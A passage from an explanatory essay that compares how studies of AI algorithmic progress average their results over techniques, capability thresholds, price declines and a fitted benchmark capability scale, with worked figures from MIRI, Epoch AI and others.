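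Lifland and colleagues had little evidence for choosing M, so they weighed general considerations, checked a few combinations and took a middle value. Their clearest test was HotpotQA, where ReAct had a multiplier of about 4 and LATS about 400. If the two had stacked perfectly, their combined multiplier would have been 1,600. The measured figure was about 1,850, although Lifland and colleagues had expected the two to combine badly. However, they note that some combinations would cost too much in practice, and that techniques tested on tasks that suit them may not combine as well on others.

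The formula's result also depends on how the techniques are sorted into categories, which is another weakness. Suppose two techniques each have a multiplier of 10, and together they give the full 100. The formula gives 100 if they are in the same category, but 10 × 10^0.6, or about 40, if they are in separate ones.

The trend also mixes better methods with heavier use of compute when the model runs. Lifland and colleagues say this makes the estimate too high, while techniques they missed make it too low. They expect the errors to roughly cancel, but ask readers not to take the figure of one order of magnitude a year too seriously.

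### Averaging over capability levels

The estimate in *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) is an average over levels of capability instead of techniques. The paper is from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced AI. Catch-up progress is how quickly the training compute needed for an already achieved capability falls. It can be faster than progress at the frontier because later developers can learn from the first model or train on its output.

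Capability here is a score on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. The index is itself an average, with equal weight on ten benchmarks. For each threshold (5 points, 10 points and so on), MIRI listed the models that reached it with less training compute than any earlier one, then fitted a straight line to the logarithm of their compute over time. The slope of the line is a yearly rate. The weights are MIRI's own judgment:

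| Score reached | Record-setting models | Months covered | Fall in compute per year | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 29 | 16 | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 13 | 70 | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 28 | 11 | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 28 | 8.6 | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 12 | 210 | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 9 | 17 | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 8 | 26 | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 8 | 17 | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 7 | 30,000 | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 1 | 2.1 | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 2 | 11 | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 2 | 5.7 | 0 |

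The lowest levels get less weight because the data contain few weak models from before 2023. GPT-4 counts as the first model to reach 5, 10, 15 and 20 points, though weaker models had probably reached some of those levels earlier. The top three levels get no weight because each has only two record-setting models.

MIRI averaged the slopes, which are in orders of magnitude, and got 1.76 a year. This is the logarithm of a weighted geometric mean of 57, which MIRI rounds to 60. It also reports the median of all twelve slopes, equivalent to 16-fold a year. The other means of the same data are:

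| Average | Nine levels, MIRI's weights | The same, without the 45-point level | All twelve levels, equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 3,571 | 49 | 2,532 |
| Geometric | 57 | 25 | 30 |
| Harmonic | 19.5 | 17 | 10 |
| Median | 17 | 17 | 16 |

The 45-point level accounts for nearly all of the arithmetic mean and more than doubles the geometric mean. Its series starts in February 2025 with xAI's Grok 3, which used a great deal of compute. About a week later, Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which also passed 45 points and probably used much less. Methods did not improve tenfold in that week, but the fitted line counts the drop in compute as progress. Extrapolating from seven months to a year then inflates the rate further, as with Dota. Without Grok 3, the level's rate is still about 3,300-fold a year, and the weighted geometric mean is 44.

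The headline range of 16 to 60 also combines two changes, because the 60 is weighted and the 16 is not. Weighting barely changes the median but raises the geometric mean from 30 to 57, mainly by removing the three slow levels at the top.

The median is the most stable figure in the table, but it still depends on the choice of data. When MIRI included models whose compute is less certain, such as Grok 4, the estimated rate at the 50-point level, based on two months of data, was more than 16 orders of magnitude a year. The unweighted arithmetic mean rose to about 2 quadrillion, and the median rose from 16 to 70. The weighted geometric mean barely changed, at 55, because the affected levels have no weight.

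The levels are also not independent evidence. A model that scores 46 counts at every threshold up to 45, so one wrong compute estimate can distort several slopes.

As a check, MIRI compared two Alibaba models released 7.5 months apart. The newer one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, took about 11 times less training compute than Qwen2.5-72B and beat it on the index. At the estimated rate of a 60-fold fall per year, an 11-fold fall would take about 7.1 months, which is close to the actual gap. But the newer model generates long reasoning before it answers. By MIRI's rough figures, running the index's tests cost about 38 dollars for the newer model, about 11 times the 3.40 dollars for the older one.

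MIRI expected 20-fold progress over the following year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 200. This is close to the median and the weighted harmonic mean, though MIRI also considered earlier studies in reaching it. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress in language models* gives a much lower rate, in which the compute needed halves every 8 months (about 2.8-fold progress a year), mainly because it uses different data. It covers 2012 to 2023 and only the main training run, so it leaves out later fine-tuning and the gains from reasoning models.

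### Falling prices for running models

Some researchers use prices instead of training compute. Epoch AI took the scores of leading models on six benchmarks and measured how quickly the price per token of matching each score fell. The price fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the score. For matching GPT-4 on a set of PhD-level science questions, it fell 40-fold a year. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* gives the period as April 2023 to March 2025.

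The three rates of 9, 40 and 900 have an arithmetic mean of 316, a geometric mean of 69 and a harmonic mean of 22. The fastest falls all occurred in the most recent year of the data, and Epoch AI doubts they will last, so the high end of the range is the least certain.

Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Progress*, got much lower figures. For each benchmark they fitted one equation to all the models:

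log(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × (transformed score) + β₂ × (time)

The transformation, ln(score / (1 − score)), stretches the scale near 0% and 100%. β₂ is the yearly change in the logarithm of the price for a fixed score. A single equation therefore replaces separate milestones with one slope, which amounts to averaging on a logarithmic scale. Their main sample contains only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score:

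| Benchmark | Fall in price per year | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 5.3 | 2.4 to 11.5 |
| Mock AIME (mathematics) | 11.7 | 5.3 to 25.9 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software) | 4.7 | 0.7 to 32 |

The arithmetic mean of the three is 7.2, the geometric mean is 6.6 and the harmonic mean is 6.2. Epoch AI's smallest figure is 9, so any mean of its figures is at least 9, and changing the type of mean cannot remove the difference.

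The difference must come from the data, and Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons. They measure the cost of the whole benchmark, so a low price per token doesn't count as progress if the model uses many more tokens to reach its answer. Their prices start in April 2024, after what may have been an unusually fast early period. They also have almost ten times as many models per benchmark.

Selection also affects their own results: the three figures fell to 3.8, 7.0 and 1.6 when they included every model. Their rates also vary by level, as Epoch AI's do. On GPQA Diamond, the price fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest. The arithmetic mean of those two rates is 16, the geometric 7.3 and the harmonic 3.2, so anyone who averages over levels faces the same problem as MIRI.

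To isolate the effect of better methods, they looked at models that anyone can download and run, where competition should keep prices close to cost. The price of reaching a given score with these models fell 4.6-fold a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7-fold on Mock AIME. They divided these rates by the yearly improvement in hardware, which left about 3-fold a year.

The hardware step shows how easy it is to convert a percentage into the wrong factor. The calculation assumes that hardware costs fall by 30% a year, which is a factor of 1/0.7, or 1.43. But the Epoch AI analysis cited is titled "Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year", which means a factor of 1.3. With 1.3, the two results would be 3.5 and 3.6 instead of 3.2 and 3.3. The difference is small compared with the intervals, but it would compound over several years.

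All these rates are for a fixed score. The price of running the best model at the time rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because the best models were larger and used more tokens. A company that always switches to the newest model may therefore pay more over time, even though every old capability is getting cheaper.

*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) groups models by market tier. Du finds that token prices halve every 1.10 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-range ones, so they fall only 1.9-fold and 1.6-fold a year, respectively. He finds almost no exponential trend for flagship models, because reasoning models cost far more than others. These rates are comparable with the previous ones only if the models in each tier stay equally capable. If economy models improve, the price of a fixed score falls faster than the price of the tier.

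### A fitted scale instead of an average

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* avoids choosing a mean over benchmarks by estimating a single capability number for each model. The score of a model m on a benchmark b depends on three quantities:

score = σ(α_b × (C_m − D_b))

Here C_m is the model's capability, D_b is the benchmark's difficulty, and α_b is how sharply scores on the benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%, and a model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The researchers chose the values of C_m, D_b and α_b that best reproduce 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. Two models can then be compared even if they share no benchmark, provided that other models' scores link their benchmarks.

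The unit of this scale is arbitrary, because halving every C and D and doubling every α leaves all the predicted scores unchanged. The researchers fix the scale by setting the difficulty of one benchmark, WinoGrande, to 0 and its α to 1. *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026), a paper on testing AI with number sequences, states that the choice of scale is arbitrary for any such hidden quantity. According to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), Epoch AI can combine many benchmarks because it does not tie capability to an outside measure, but the resulting index is harder to interpret.

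The arbitrary unit of capability doesn't affect compute multipliers. The researchers assume that capability rises linearly with the logarithm of training compute, and that better methods shift this line upwards. The yearly multiplier is then 10 to the power of (yearly upward shift / scaling slope). Changing the unit scales the shift and the slope by the same factor, which cancels in the ratio.

To estimate the slope, they needed models that differ in compute but use the same methods and data. They had enough data for three generations of Meta's Llama models:

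| Family | Capability gained per tenfold compute | Upward shift per year | Yearly multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.41 | 0.30 | 5 |
| Llama 2 | 0.46 | 0.26 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 20 |

They averaged the slopes across model families, which gives 0.39, and estimated the shift for that slope as about 0.30 a year. This gives a multiplier of 10^(0.30/0.39), or about 6-fold a year. Dividing a typical gain by an average slope is much the same as taking the slope-weighted mean from the previous section, but over model families instead of skills. Averaging the three yearly multipliers directly would give 6.0 (harmonic), 7.4 (geometric) or 9.7 (arithmetic).

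Most of that spread is due to Llama 3.1, whose slope the researchers distrust but found no strong reason to drop. Without it, all three means lie between 4.4 and 4.5. The researchers' uncertainty is much wider, from 1-fold to 50-fold a year. The estimate also depends on the question asked, as it did for MIRI. The 6 is for models that set records for capability, while the central estimate for models that set records for the quality of their methods is about 9.

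#### The weights hidden in the fit

A fitted scale still weights the benchmarks, even though nobody chooses the weights. We can work them out approximately. Suppose a new method raises the score on benchmark b by an amount that, on that benchmark alone, would imply a multiplier of m_b. The fit looks for the one change in capability that leaves the smallest total of squared errors in the scores. If the changes are small and the rest of the fit stays fixed, the overall multiplier M is given by

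log M = Σ S_b² × log m_b / Σ S_b²

where S_b is the number of points that a tenfold increase in compute adds on benchmark b. The fitted scale therefore produces a weighted geometric mean, in which the weights are the squares of the scaling slopes.

As a result, benchmarks on which a model scores near 0% or 100% hardly count, because their curves are flat there. With the same α, a benchmark at 50% has about 28 times the weight of one at 95%. Large gains on tasks where extra compute does little also get very little weight. In the earlier example, puzzles, coding and translation had slopes of 2, 10 and 10, and gains of 7.2, 3 and 0 points. Squaring the slopes gives weights of 4, 100 and 100. M is then only 1.65, below the slope-weighted mean of 2.9 and even the harmonic mean of 2.0.

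The weights also depend on how designers group questions into benchmarks. The researchers fitted average scores instead of answers to individual questions, which are unavailable for many benchmarks. Splitting a benchmark into two similar halves would therefore make it count twice without adding any questions. They also think their selection of benchmarks probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning.

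The model assumes that one number describes a system's ability, and it predicts most benchmarks fairly well. But Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which tests identifying where photographs were taken, Gemini models did better than predicted and several Claude models did worse. If a method helped only with coding, the model would attribute part of the gain to a small rise in general capability and leave the rest as prediction errors on the coding benchmarks. The yearly multiplier would include only the rise in general capability.
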